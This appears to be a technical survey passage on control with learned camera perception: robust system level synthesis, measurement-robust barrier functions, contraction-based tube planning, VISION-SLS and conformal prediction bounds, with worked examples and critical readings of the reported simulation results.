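The responses have to be compatible with the dynamics. In the scalar system, a push of 1 produces an offset of 1 at the next step, so Φxw(1) = 1. That offset has two consequences. The dynamics turn it into 1.2, which has the same effect as a new push of 1.2 one step later. The camera also detects the offset, and the controller reacts just as it would to a perception error of 1. Hence

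Φxw(t+1) = 1.2 Φxw(t) + Φxe(t)

If Φxe were zero throughout, the controller would not use the camera, and the effect of a push would grow as 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. Setting Φxe(1) to −1.2 and all later terms to zero removes a push in one step and corresponds to K = 1.2. An engineer could instead set Φxe(1) to −0.6 and finish the correction one step later. The delayed half of the correction would have to be 20% larger, so Φxe(2) = −0.72 and the error gain rises from 1.2 to 1.32.

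For systems with several states, the corresponding equations contain the matrices A, B and C. Wang, Matni and Doyle proved that any responses that satisfy these equations can come from an actual feedback controller. The error gain is the largest row sum of absolute values in Φxe(1), Φxe(2) and so on, placed side by side, so an upper limit on it is a convex constraint. With a worst-case objective of the kind described earlier, the design is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably even with many thousands of unknowns.

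The list of responses is infinite, so a computer needs a cut-off. One option is to require the effect of every error and disturbance to vanish after a fixed number of steps, which a linear controller can always achieve if the system is controllable and observable. Otherwise, the engineer can allow some effect to remain after the cut-off but limit its size. The loss in performance then shrinks exponentially as the cut-off moves later.

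Model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step, could also keep the system inside the certified region by including that region among its constraints. Dean and colleagues mention this option but note that it is not easy to guarantee in advance that a feasible plan will always exist. They chose system level synthesis because it directly exposes the effect of perception errors. *Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, a University of Washington thesis, also covers controllers that are robust to state-dependent errors.

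### Tracking against sensitivity to errors

To use the theorem in a design, Dean and colleagues replace d with quantities that describe the task. The vehicle follows a sequence of waypoints, each at most Δ from the previous one and at most ρ from a training point. Each jump to a new waypoint acts like a push on the tracking error. If h is the largest tracking error that jumps of size at most 1 can cause with exact perception, then d is at most hΔ + ρ. The theorem's condition becomes

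(S + R0/r) g + (Δ/r) h + ρ/r ≤ 1

The designer adds this constraint to the synthesis problem. Its terms can sum to at most 1, so a more sensitive controller leaves less room for large jumps between waypoints or for a path far from the training data.

In the scalar system with K = 1.2, h is 1 because the vehicle reaches each waypoint one step late. For r = 0.3, ρ = 0.05, S = 0.4 and the usual R0, perception takes up 0.56 of the budget and the distance from the data takes up 0.17. The waypoints can then be up to 0.082 apart. With S = 0.2, they can be up to 0.154 apart, so a flatter perception error allows the vehicle to move almost twice as fast.

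The same gain minimises both g and h in this system, so the designer faces no conflict between them. In the stable system with 0.8 in place of 1.2, the two goals pull in opposite directions. The table gives the largest distance from the training data for Δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.05 and R0 = 0.02, assuming that the slope bound holds far enough out:

| K | Tracking gain h | Error gain g | Distance for S = 0.4 | Distance for S = 1.2 |
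|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 2.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The guarantee for the better perception map is strongest at a gain of 0.8, which tracks the waypoints most closely. With the worse map, the best choice is to ignore the camera, but this would not work for an unstable system, which needs feedback to stay near the data.

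Dean and colleagues note that their constraint guarantees a finite cost but not a small one. Their full procedure therefore also minimises the worst-case cost for perception errors up to a level γ, and requires that γ be at least as large as the theorem's error bound. For each fixed γ the problem is convex, so the designer can solve it for a range of values and keep the best result. (The version in the thesis carries over the error bound without the factor S. For S below 1 this makes the controller more cautious than necessary, since it prepares for errors that cannot occur.)

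### Control with a uniform bound

If the training data fill the operating region, the designer may have a uniform bound ε on the perception error there. Because this bound does not depend on how far the vehicle strays from a training point, a certainty-equivalent controller can be good enough without any special constraint.

Dean and Recht compare such a controller with the same linear control law acting on exact perception. Suppose the uniform bound holds wherever the perceived coordinates are at most r in size, and let r_max be the largest value they reach with exact perception. Proposition 1 of their paper requires

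r_max + g ε ≤ r

where g counts only deviations in the perceived coordinates. This means that the sampled region must extend beyond the planned path by at least the deviation that perception errors can cause. The step-by-step induction applies here too, with ε as the limit on every error.

For commands up to 0.5, this condition permits a uniform error of at most 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417. The perception map that was wrong by up to 0.4 between −1 and 1 therefore satisfies it.

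Under this condition, the cost exceeds the cost with exact perception by at most ε times a gain. The cost is the largest ratio of a deviation or an input to its permitted size, and the gain measures how strongly perception errors affect that ratio. In the scalar system with K = 1.2, errors of size 1 can shift the position by 1.2 and the input by 2.64, because the input reacts to the current error and also corrects the offset from the previous one. If the position may deviate by 0.5 and the input may reach 1.5, the two ratios are 2.4 and 1.76, and the gain is the larger, 2.4. A perception error of at most 0.1 then adds at most 0.24 to the cost. A controller with a cost of 0.6 under exact perception would therefore have a cost of at most 0.84, which is below 1, so it would stay within all its limits.

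The proof is short because both loops use the same control law and therefore have the same responses. The loops differ only in their perception errors, and the triangle inequality separates the effect of those errors. Dean and Recht call the difference suboptimality, which is accurate if the control law is the best one for exact perception. Even then, a different law might do better with imperfect perception, since the law that tracks best may have a large error gain. The paper therefore describes a synthesis problem that includes errors of size ε in the cost and the condition on the region as a constraint.

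A robust controller needs training data only around the path and a slope bound that extends far enough from the path, but the designer has to limit the controller's error gain. A certainty-equivalent controller can use almost any stabilising control law, but it needs a uniform bound over the region, which requires a large number of images.

### The simulations of 2019

In 2019, Dean and colleagues tested the robust design on two simulated tasks. In both, a vehicle with the drone's simple dynamics followed a periodic path, and the perception map estimated its position.

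One task used 64-by-64-pixel images of the blurry white circle, with a linear perception map. The other used 800-by-600-pixel dashboard images from CARLA, with either of two perception maps. One was visual odometry, which used about 200 reference images from a single drive. The other was a small neural network with one convolutional layer, followed by a linear fit, and it used about 30,000 training images from around the path.

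Dean and colleagues designed four controllers for each perception map. Two were the standard designs described earlier, which they call nominal. The two robust controllers had the same objectives plus the theorem's constraint on the error gain. All responses had to vanish after 200 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time.

The preprint plots the tracking errors over 200 runs, though the poster gives 100 for the driving task. The robust controllers kept the system within a bounded neighbourhood of the training data, whereas the nominal controllers failed using the same perception maps. Each robust controller differed from its nominal counterpart only in an added limit on the error gain, so the comparison is good evidence that this limit prevents such failures.

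According to the poster, the nominal controllers failed less often with visual odometry than with the neural network. Dean and colleagues attribute this to the different slopes of the two error functions. Their explanation agrees with the small-gain condition, under which a controller with a given error gain can be safe with one perception map and unsafe with another.

The evidence for the numerical guarantees is weaker. The paper does not list the values of S, R0, r and g for these simulations, so readers cannot check whether the runs met the theorem's condition or how close the observed errors came to the bound. The vehicle also followed the simulated dynamics exactly and stayed near a path that the training images covered densely. On a real car, the tyres and steering behave differently from the model, and these differences can also push the vehicle away from the training data.

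## Nonlinear dynamics and hard safety limits

In a nonlinear system, the deviation caused by perception errors cannot simply be added to the path the system would follow with exact perception. A car drifts sideways at its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading relative to the lane. A heading error of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) therefore produces a drift of 0.5 metres per second at a speed of 5 metres per second and 2 metres per second at a speed of 20, so no single error gain fits both speeds. The guarantee for linear systems also limits only how far the system strays from the training data, and a wall may lie within that distance.

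### Barrier functions with a margin for perception error

An engineer can describe the region where the vehicle may be by a function h(x) that is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a wall at position 0, h(x) = x will do. The vehicle never leaves the region if its controller limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = h, the vehicle may approach the wall at 1 metre per second from a metre away, at 10 cm per second from 10 cm away, and not at all once it touches the wall. If some input satisfies this condition at every permitted state, h is a control barrier function. Dean, Taylor and colleagues call the permitted region the safe set, which is separate from the certified region where perception is accurate.

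They consider dynamics of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x) u

where x' is the rate of change of the state. The motion may depend on the state in any smooth enough way, but it is linear in the input. Write c(x, u) for dh/dt + α(h), so that the barrier condition reads c(x, u) ≥ 0. The controller cannot evaluate this at the true state x. It has only the estimate x̂, which differs from x by at most ε.

The value of c at the estimate still limits its value at the true state. Three terms make up c: the part of dh/dt that arises without any input, the part proportional to the input, and α(h). Let L₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the first part, L₂ that of α(h), and L₃ that of the factor in front of the input. Moving from x̂ to x changes c by at most ε (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ ‖u‖), so any input with

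c(x̂, u) ≥ ε (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ ‖u‖)

satisfies the barrier condition at the true state too. If such an input exists, with a little to spare, for every image from the permitted region, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The bound ε may differ from one image to the next, so a blocked view in one corner doesn't have to slow the vehicle elsewhere. (The theorem assumes the three constants only for the permitted region. Near its edge an estimate can lie slightly outside, so in practice the constants have to hold a little beyond it.)

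For the system x' = u with the wall at 0 and α(h) = h, c is u + x̂ at the estimate. L₁ and L₃ are zero, L₂ is 1, and the condition becomes

u ≥ −x̂ + ε

Suppose the driver keeps ordering full speed towards the wall, and a filter replaces each order with the nearest input that passes the safety test. If perception overestimates the distance by the full ε, the filtered input is −x, and the vehicle approaches the wall without crossing it. If perception underestimates the distance by ε, the vehicle stops 2ε from the wall. With ε = 0.2, the vehicle ends up between 0 and 0.4 from the wall. Without the margin, it could settle 0.2 behind the wall in the worst case. With the margin, the overshoot in this system is no larger than the amount by which the real error exceeds ε. For example, if the real error reached 0.22, the robust filter would let the vehicle go 0.02 past the wall.

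### When no input passes

In the last example a large enough input always passes. This changes when the effect of the input depends on the state. Imagine a boat that a current pushes towards a quay at 0.1 metres per second, with a thruster that loses strength near the quay:

x' = −0.1 + (0.3 + x) u

With h = x and α(h) = h, both L₂ and L₃ are 1. For an estimate of x̂ = 0, the filter requires 0.3u − 0.1 ≥ ε (1 + |u|), which gives these inputs:

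| Bound ε | Smallest input that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | none |

More thrust pushes the boat away from the quay, but it also increases the uncertainty about the thrust's effect. At ε = 0.3, these effects cancel. In general, no input meets the condition if the input's coefficient is no larger than ε L₃ and zero input does not meet the condition with its margin of ε (L₁ + L₂).

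The condition applies at the estimate, which can also be wrong by ε. A boat at the quay may appear to be at −ε, where the thruster's strength seems to be only 0.3 − ε. That strength must exceed ε, so a guarantee for every possible image requires ε below 0.15. Dean, Taylor and colleagues obtain the same factor of 2 in their general condition on the perception error at each state.

The theory does not account for motor limits. For x' = u with ε = 0.2, the filter requires a vehicle that touches the wall but appears to be 0.2 behind it to move away at 0.4 or faster, which a motor with a top speed of 0.3 cannot do. The failure is harmless here because a vehicle that stands still cannot hit the wall. The filter requires the extra speed because it also allows for positions behind the wall, where the vehicle cannot be.

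Finding the nearest input that passes is a second-order cone program, a small convex problem that standard software solves at every control step. Dean, Taylor and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable, which allows violations of the condition but penalizes them heavily, so that the program always has a solution. With a quadratic penalty of 100 and a driver who keeps commanding a speed of 1 towards the wall, the vehicle in the simple example would settle 0.005 behind the wall in the worst case. The safety theorem also requires the controller's input to have a finite local Lipschitz constant. The paper shows this for the filter with slack, which need not enforce the barrier condition, but leaves it open for the strict filter.

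### The Segway simulation

Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Two barrier functions limited its pitch by reducing how fast it could tilt further as it approached its largest permitted lean. They compared the filter with a standard one that treated the estimate as exact.

One test shifted the Segway's measured pitch angle by a constant 0.2. In the other, kernel ridge regression estimated the position and pitch angle from 15 images a second from a fixed virtual camera. In both tests, the standard filter let the Segway leave the permitted region, and the robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside.

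The largest perception error in the camera test was 0.183 with the standard filter and 0.201 with the robust one. The robust filter kept the system safe, but the error exceeded the bound assumed in its guarantee by 0.001. The paper shows only one run per filter in each test, always from the same starting state. The Lipschitz constants were the largest slopes between neighbouring points of a grid around the balanced position, so they may be too small. The theorem also assumes that a single image determines the whole state, but the learned model didn't supply the pitch rate, which appears in both barrier functions. The simulation illustrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't establish a safety guarantee for the Segway.

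### Tubes around a plan

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, presents a method that extracts only part of the state from each image and uses an observer to estimate the rest. The method relies on contraction theory, which studies whether neighbouring trajectories of a nonlinear system converge. If they converge at a known exponential rate, a bounded disturbance can push the system only a bounded distance from its planned trajectory.

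Two such distances matter. The tracking tube contains every state where the vehicle may be while it follows the plan, and the estimation tube contains every estimate that the observer may produce for a given true state. For the system x' = u + w, with gusts w of at most 0.05, let the controller correct the estimated deviation from the plan at rate 1 and the observer correct its estimate at the same rate. If the perception error is at most 0.1, the half-widths D_c of the tracking tube and D_e of the estimation tube change as

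D_e' = −D_e + 0.1 + 0.05

D_c' = −D_c + D_e + 0.05

and settle at 0.15 and 0.20. The perception bound enters the estimation tube directly and the tracking tube only through D_e, because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong input. A plan that stays more than 0.20 from every wall is then safe once the tubes have settled.

If the error bound grows with distance from the plan, the two equations form a loop. For a perception error of at most 0.1 + 0.4 D_c, the tracking tube settles at 0.33 instead of 0.20, and if the coefficient of D_c is 1, the tube never stops growing. The small-gain condition applies here again, in continuous time. When the error is fairly even across the sampled region, Chou and colleagues avoid the loop by using one bound for the whole region.

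For nonlinear systems, they measure both distances with weights that may vary with the state, and search for weights under which the system contracts. One more constant links the tubes by bounding how much harm a wrong estimate does through the controller. Many inputs make the vehicle converge fast enough, so they count as a disturbance only the amount by which an input misses this acceptable range. This gives a tighter bound than comparing the inputs for the estimated and true states. For example, if the vehicle x' = u is 0.5 to the right of its plan, any input of −0.5 or below is acceptable. An estimate of 0.6 leads to an input of −0.6, which does no harm, while an estimate of 0.3 leads to −0.3, which misses the range by 0.2.

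The planner grows a tree of short manoeuvres from the starting point until one branch reaches the goal. It computes the tubes along each new manoeuvre and rejects the manoeuvre if

- the tracking tube touches an obstacle or leaves the region that the training images cover,
- the vehicle or its estimate could reach states where the controller or the observer no longer contracts, or
- either tube becomes wider than the range for which the constants are valid.

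### Estimated constants and results

If all the constants are valid, every plan the method returns leads to the goal without a collision. Chou and colleagues estimate the constants from validation data with extreme value theory. For the simulated car, they needed Lipschitz constants for the controller, the network and the perception error. If each holds with 97.5% probability, the probability that all three hold could be as low as 92.5%. The car's controller constant is 3.28 and its tracking converges at rate 2.5, so each unit of estimation error can add as much as 1.3 units of tracking error. For the simulated quadrotor, it can add as much as 4.5 units. An underestimated constant therefore makes the tracking tube too narrow even where the perception bound is right.

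The comparison planners used the same controller and observer as the full method. One skipped the checks on where the tubes are valid, and the other assumed perfect state estimates. The table counts the runs in which the system left its tubes:

| Task | Runs | Full method | Without validity checks: tracking / estimation | With perfect estimates assumed: tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 150 | 0 | 90 / 101 | 60 |
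| Quadrotor | 150 | 0 | 61 / 76 | 142 |
| Robot arm | 100 | 0 | 0 / 44 | not tested |

Only the plans differed, so the failures show that this perception map is good enough for some paths but not others. In all 100 runs, the arm determined the orientation of the rubber duck in its gripper to within the required 0.1 radians by moving the duck to where the camera saw it better. An arm that held still for the same time succeeded in 7 runs. None of 150 runs left its tube, so the probability of leaving a tube is below 2% with 95% confidence, for starts and goals drawn in the same way.

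All of this took place in simulation, with noise-free training labels, which the slope estimates require. The method also requires known obstacle positions. Chou and colleagues list both requirements as weaknesses, along with the conservative plans that result from assuming the worst disturbance.

### VISION-SLS and its fitted envelope

VISION-SLS (Leeman and colleagues, April 2026) extends system level synthesis, the linear design method that optimises closed-loop responses, to nonlinear systems. It plans a path with the full nonlinear model and then linearises the dynamics along it, so the matrices A and B change from step to step. Feedback keeps the vehicle in a tube around this path, and a separate bound must cover the linearisation error, which is tiny in a narrow tube but grows quickly as the tube widens. For a car on a straight path at 5 metres per second, the linear model's error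 in sideways speed is less than a millimetre per second at a heading deviation of 0.1 radians and 10 cm per second at 0.5.

Each image first passes through DINOv2, a large network that learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs. A small network then compresses those features into a few numbers (three for the car), which should match a linear function C x of the state. The perception error is the difference between these numbers and C x. Since it varies with the state, Leeman and colleagues fit a polynomial envelope b(x) that is meant to lie above the error at every state.

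They measure the mismatch r_i at a set of calibration states x_i and choose the polynomial that minimises

sum of b(x_i) + μ × sum of ξ_i

plus a penalty on large coefficients, subject to b(x_i) ≥ r_i − ξ_i. The slack ξ_i, which cannot be negative, is the amount by which the envelope may fall short at x_i. Without it, a single failed image would push the envelope up over a wide area.

The weight μ on the slack determines how many images the envelope leaves out. Suppose five of 500 calibration errors lie above it. Raising the envelope by 0.01 everywhere adds 5 to the first sum and reduces the total slack by 0.05. With μ = 50, the weighted slack falls by only 2.5, less than the 5 added, so the envelope stays where it is. With μ = 200, it falls by 10, and the envelope rises until at most two errors remain above it. Apart from the effect of the penalty on coefficients, the fit leaves out at most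 a fraction 1/μ of the images. The size of the excess makes no difference, whether the errors lie a centimetre or 10 metres above the envelope.

The envelope is thus closer to a high percentile of the error than to an upper bound. It is also smooth. For the car, it is a third-order polynomial in the two position coordinates, with ten coefficients. It therefore cannot follow a narrow spike like the flawed band around 0.5, and it ignores any effect of heading on the error, but the optimiser can evaluate it and its slope almost instantly. Leeman and colleagues note that Lipschitz bounds and network verifiers can give rigorous limits, but these are typically too cautious or not smooth.

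### Taking a detour to see better

The tube at any later step depends on the earlier perception errors, and therefore on the envelope at the planned states. VISION-SLS optimises the path and the feedback together and includes the size of the tube in the objective it minimises, which makes a detour through states with a low envelope worthwhile.

Leeman and colleagues illustrate this with the light-dark problem, a standard test in which a point has to move to a target in a plane. They set the perception error to

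0.02 (p − 2)²

where p is the horizontal position. Start and target both have p = 0, where the error can reach 0.08, while at p = 2 it vanishes. The optimised path swings out towards the accurate region and returns to the target. According to the conference paper by Leeman and colleagues, this lowers the tube cost from 832 to 660, compared with a controller that plans as though perception were exact.

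The car is in a similar situation in a simulated parking lot, where an almost opaque patch hides the middle of the overhead camera's view. VISION-SLS steers the car around the patch, while the certainty-equivalent design keeps the car under it for longer and has a wider tube.

The optimisation alternates between improving the path and recomputing the feedback and tubes. Leeman and colleagues call the coupling between these steps heuristic, so the resulting path may not be the best one.

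### Success and violation rates

They compared the method with two others on four simulated tasks, with 15 random starting states and 50 runs from each, or 750 runs per method and task. The certainty-equivalent design computes its tubes only after planning. The non-robust design also looks for places with accurate perception, but leaves no margin between the path and the limits. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of runs that violated a constraint:

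| Task | Input to perception | VISION-SLS | Certainty-equivalent | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | position with artificial error | 100% / 0% | 90.13% / 9.87% | 87.73% / 12.27% |
| Car | overhead camera images | 98.53% / 1.6% | 93.47% / 6.53% | 48.13% / 55.87% |
| Quadrotor | onboard camera images | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 29.47% / 92.8% |
| Humanoid backflip | joint angles and body pose | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 2% / 98% |

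Only the car and the quadrotor used images. The humanoid example, with 59 state variables, was a test of whether the computation scales, and its perception error had the same small bound everywhere. Another comparison, on a small racing car, used lidar instead of a camera.

The margins made a large difference in every task except light-dark, where the non-robust design did only slightly worse than the certainty-equivalent one. The benefit of planning for better perception shows up in the success rates for light-dark and the car. For the quadrotor, the certainty-equivalent design also succeeded every time, though with wider tubes. (The preprint says in one sentence that this design collides with obstacles, which contradicts both its table and its next few sentences.)

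The car's 1.6% violation rate means 12 violations in 750 runs. The successes and violations add up to 751, so at least one run counts as both. This is possible because a run succeeds if it reaches the target without a collision, even if it breaks another limit, such as the one on speed. *Seeing is Believing* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), the abstract that the conference published for this work, claims zero observed constraint violations, but the table in the conference paper still lists the 1.6%.

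### What the proof covers and what the tests measured

Proposition 3 of Leeman and colleagues states that the vehicle respects every limit on its state and inputs throughout the planned period, which is only 4.5 seconds for the car and 0.6 seconds for the backflip. It assumes that disturbances stay within their known limits, that the linearisation bound holds, and that the envelope covers the perception error wherever the vehicle may be in its tube. No violation is possible under these assumptions, so at least one assumption must have failed in the 12 runs.

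The linearisation bound is one candidate. Leeman and colleagues left it out of their software because, they said, the tubes satisfied the constraints in 100% of cases without it. Their figures for the car do not support this reason.

The envelope is the other candidate. They measured its coverage for the car at 500 random states that played no part in the fit:

| Calibration images | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
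|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors under the envelope | 91.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99% | 99% |

The last increase, from 500 to 1,500 images, brought no gain, as one would expect if the slack determines how many errors stay above the envelope. With 500 test states, a measured 99% is compatible with a true share between about 97.7% and 99.7%. The car takes 30 steps per run, so if each image had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the envelope, 26% of the runs would contain at least one such image. Far fewer runs violated a limit, so most excesses must have been too small or too brief to cause a violation. The published figures don't show which of the two assumptions failed in the 12 runs.

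The random test states also differ from the states the car visits under its controller. Leeman and colleagues describe the envelope as most reliable near the calibration data, and recommend refitting it for a new environment while leaving the networks unchanged.

In a hardware test, a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, drove through an office using images from its own camera. Its perception map was trained on 1,096 images taken in varying light. In three runs the robot stayed within its tubes and avoided the furniture. These results are encouraging, but a robot that fails half the time could easily succeed in three runs. The perception bound was a constant 0.05, which covered 99.8% of the errors along the route. Because the bound was the same everywhere, the experiment tested the margins and the feedback but not the search for better views.

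### Choosing between the methods

A filter suits a vehicle that already has a controller and a clear boundary it must not cross. It needs no plan and works as long as at least one control input passes its safety check. The two planners suit a known route from start to goal, and they can reject a path in advance if perception along it is too poor.

| | Barrier filter | Contraction planner | VISION-SLS |
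|---|---|---|---|
| What perception must supply | the whole state from one image | part of the state, the rest from the sequence | a few numbers that determine the state over several images |
| Perception bound | a limit for every image from the permitted region | a uniform or Lipschitz bound in the sampled region | a fitted envelope in the tube |
| Other estimates needed | three Lipschitz constants | controller and network constants | a linearisation bound |
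| Computation in the examples | one small problem per control step | 45 seconds to 6 minutes per plan | 1.2 seconds to 3.2 hours per plan |

In the simplest case, the filter and the contraction planner are equally conservative. For x' = u without gusts and with a perception error of at most 0.1, the contraction planner keeps its path 0.1 from the wall, and the vehicle ends up between 0 and 0.2 away, as it does with the filter. The two methods differ when the dynamics are nonlinear. The filter multiplies the error by Lipschitz constants for the whole permitted region, so one place where the dynamics change abruptly makes it more conservative everywhere. It also treats each image separately, whereas the contraction planner uses the sequence. However, the contraction planner describes each tube by a single distance, even if the vehicle can deviate much further in one direction than in another.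 VISION-SLS bounds the deviation in each direction separately. For a linear system with a fixed feedback law, its margins are the smallest that rule out a violation. Its conservatism comes from the bounds on linearisation and perception errors.

VISION-SLS took longest to compute the backflip, and most of that time went to finding the path. The car, the quadrotor and the TurtleBot each took less than six seconds. The contraction planner took 2.5 minutes on average for its car, using code that Chou and colleagues had not optimised.

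An engineer can sometimes detect during operation that a bound was wrong. With the contraction planner, if the estimate is further from the plan than the two tubes together allow, some constant was too small or a disturbance too large. An estimate within that limit doesn't prove the bounds correct, because a perception error can keep the estimate near the plan while the vehicle leaves its tube, as when a camera freezes on the right image. Leeman and colleagues mention conformal prediction as another way to set the envelope in VISION-SLS, which would give a statistical guarantee on the share of errors the envelope covers.

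## Statistical bounds from calibration data

Conformal prediction uses errors measured on calibration data to compute a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It requires no Lipschitz constant or assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and it treats the perception map as a black box. However, the probability is an average, so it may not hold at a vehicle's particular location.

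### Scores, ranks and exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the split version of the method, which keeps training and calibration data apart. For a perception map it has four steps:

1. Train the perception map and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that measures how wrong an output is, such as the size of the perception error.
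3. Compute the score for n calibration images with known positions, and sort the results.
4. Choose a permitted failure rate α and take the k-th smallest score as the bound, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 scores and a failure rate of 5%, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.08, the estimate for a new image is within 0.08 of the true position with at least 95% probability.

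The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 99 calibration scores and the new score are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration scores, k is larger than n and the bound is infinite.

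The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 scores, the true coverage probability typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

### What the average hides

The perception map with the flawed band around 0.5 is exact on 99.9% of the positions between −1 and 1. The conformal bound, which is the 95th smallest error among 99 random calibration positions, exceeds zero only if at least five of those positions fall in the band, which practically never happens. The resulting bound of zero is correct because it holds for 99.9% of new positions, but a vehicle commanded to hold its position at 0.5 still leaves the interval.

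Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires a coverage probability of 95% at each test point. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Under marginal coverage, the predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for the others.

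A pointwise bound on the perception error corresponds to conditional coverage. If the error at a given state is fixed, the probability is only over the draw of the data.

### Why calibration data alone cannot give a pointwise bound

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. In Barber and colleagues' version, any method with such a guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length for every distribution, at almost every point that does not itself have positive probability.

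A perception map could have an error of M throughout a tiny band around any given position, with the band containing one millionth of the distribution. With 1,000 data points, there is a 99.9% chance that none falls in the band, and the data then look exactly as they would without this flaw. A guarantee that holds at every position also applies in the band, so the interval there must contain M with 95% probability if the flaw exists, and therefore with at least 94.9% probability if it doesn't. Since M can be any number, the interval must contain every number with at least 94.9% probability, which makes its expected length infinite. If the error cannot leave a range 10 metres wide, the same argument gives an expected length of at least 9.49 metres, which is hardly better than having no camera.

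For perception, calibration data alone therefore cannot supply a finite bound that holds at every position with a stated probability, for any camera or perception map. The theorem does not imply that any particular perception map has a large error somewhere. It also allows pointwise bounds at positions that the vehicle returns to exactly. For example, a robot that stops at ten fixed docking stations could have 99 calibration images and a separate bound for each station.

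Assuming smoothness gets around the theorem because it rules out the band used in the proof. If the error satisfies the slope bound of Dean and colleagues with S = 0.4 and is zero at one position, it is at most 0.004 at a position 0.01 away, so M cannot be arbitrary. Barber and colleagues cite work that assumes a smooth distribution and achieves conditional coverage as the amount of data goes to infinity.

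### Coverage for regions instead of points

A weaker requirement is 95% coverage on average over every subset that contains at least a share δ of the test distribution. A simple method achieves this by lowering the overall failure rate from α = 5% to αδ. For example, if the bound fails on at most 0.5% of all positions, it fails on at most 5% of any subset that contains a tenth of them. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method with this guarantee produces shorter intervals on average.

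To protect a subset as small as the flawed band, the overall failure rate has to be 0.005%, which requires at least 19,999 calibration scores. About 20 of them would fall in the band, so the largest score, and therefore the bound, would be about 0.5. This bound would apply everywhere, including the 99.9% of positions where perception is exact.

Restricting the subsets makes useful bounds possible. If the engineer fixes a list of regions, such as ten stretches of road, calibrating each region separately is enough. Barber and colleagues also consider richer collections, such as all balls. They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. Balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. For balls in the three coordinates of a car, this is only 4, so a moderate amount of data gives bounds close to the best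 possible. For balls in the space of images with 360,000 pixel values, it is 360,001. If images could vary freely in that space, any method would need at least about 180,000 data points to improve on the simple one.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, average the failure probability over a neighbourhood of each test point, and their main version limits the root mean square of the result instead of its mean. If a bound fails throughout one stretch of road, a mean failure rate of 5% allows that stretch to contain 5% of the test positions, whereas a root mean square of 5% allows only about 0.25%. This is because a failure probability of 1 on a share w of the positions contributes w to the mean square, which may not exceed 0.05² = 0.0025. The guarantee is exact for a finite sample and needs no assumption about the distribution, but failures confined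 to a region much narrower than the neighbourhoods can still go unnoticed.

Lee and Ren also put earlier proposals into a common form. Conditional coverage holds exactly when every weighted average of the failure probability, with nonnegative weights, is at most α. Calibrating by region enforces this bound only for weights that are constant on one region and zero elsewhere. Another proposal centres the weights on a randomly shifted copy of the test point. Each proposal allows the failure probability to exceed α at some points, as long as the averages under its chosen weights do not.

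### One score for a whole trajectory

A vehicle relies on many images in a row, so the bound has to hold for all of them. For a trajectory of 50 steps and a total failure rate of 5%, the simplest approach allows each step a failure rate of 0.1%, so that the 50 rates add up to 5%. A finite bound at that rate requires at least 999 calibration scores per step, and therefore at least 999 trajectories, since each trajectory provides one score per step.

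The alternative is to give each trajectory one score, its largest perception error over all 50 steps. The errors within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, because only the trajectories have to be exchangeable. Then 19 trajectories are enough, and the bound is the largest of their scores. But with so few, there is a 13.5% chance that the true failure rate is above 10%. Using 1,500 trajectories almost eliminates this risk.

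A single score also gives a single bound for the whole trajectory. If the error is typically 0.05 for the first 40 steps and 0.5 for the last ten, the bound will be at least about 0.5 throughout. Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann (2024) avoid this by weighting the errors differently at each step. In the example, one could divide the early errors by 0.05 and the late ones by 0.5 before taking the maximum. If the conformal bound on this score is 1.2, the error bounds are 0.06 for the early steps and 0.6 for the late ones. The weights must come from separate trajectories, because choosing them on the calibration data would break exchangeability. An engineer could use a fitted envelope the same way, dividing each error by the envelope's value at that state.

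### Conformal bounds inside a controller

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, consider sensors whose random noise has an unknown distribution, so two images from the same state can lead to different estimates. They use conformal prediction to quantify the uncertainty of the estimate, and build the result into a controller based on measurement-robust barrier functions. In such a controller, a conformal bound can replace the error limit ε.

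The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to extend statistical bounds from a grid of states to the states in between if the sensor and the estimator are continuous. For the scalar system, an engineer could take 99 noisy images at each of 21 grid positions and calculate a separate 95% bound for each position. If the error changes with position at a rate of at most 0.4 when the noise is held fixed, adding 0.02 extends these bounds to all positions between −1 and 1, as it did for exact measurements. The resulting pointwise bound has a coverage probability of 95% and requires 2,079 images and an assumed Lipschitz constant.

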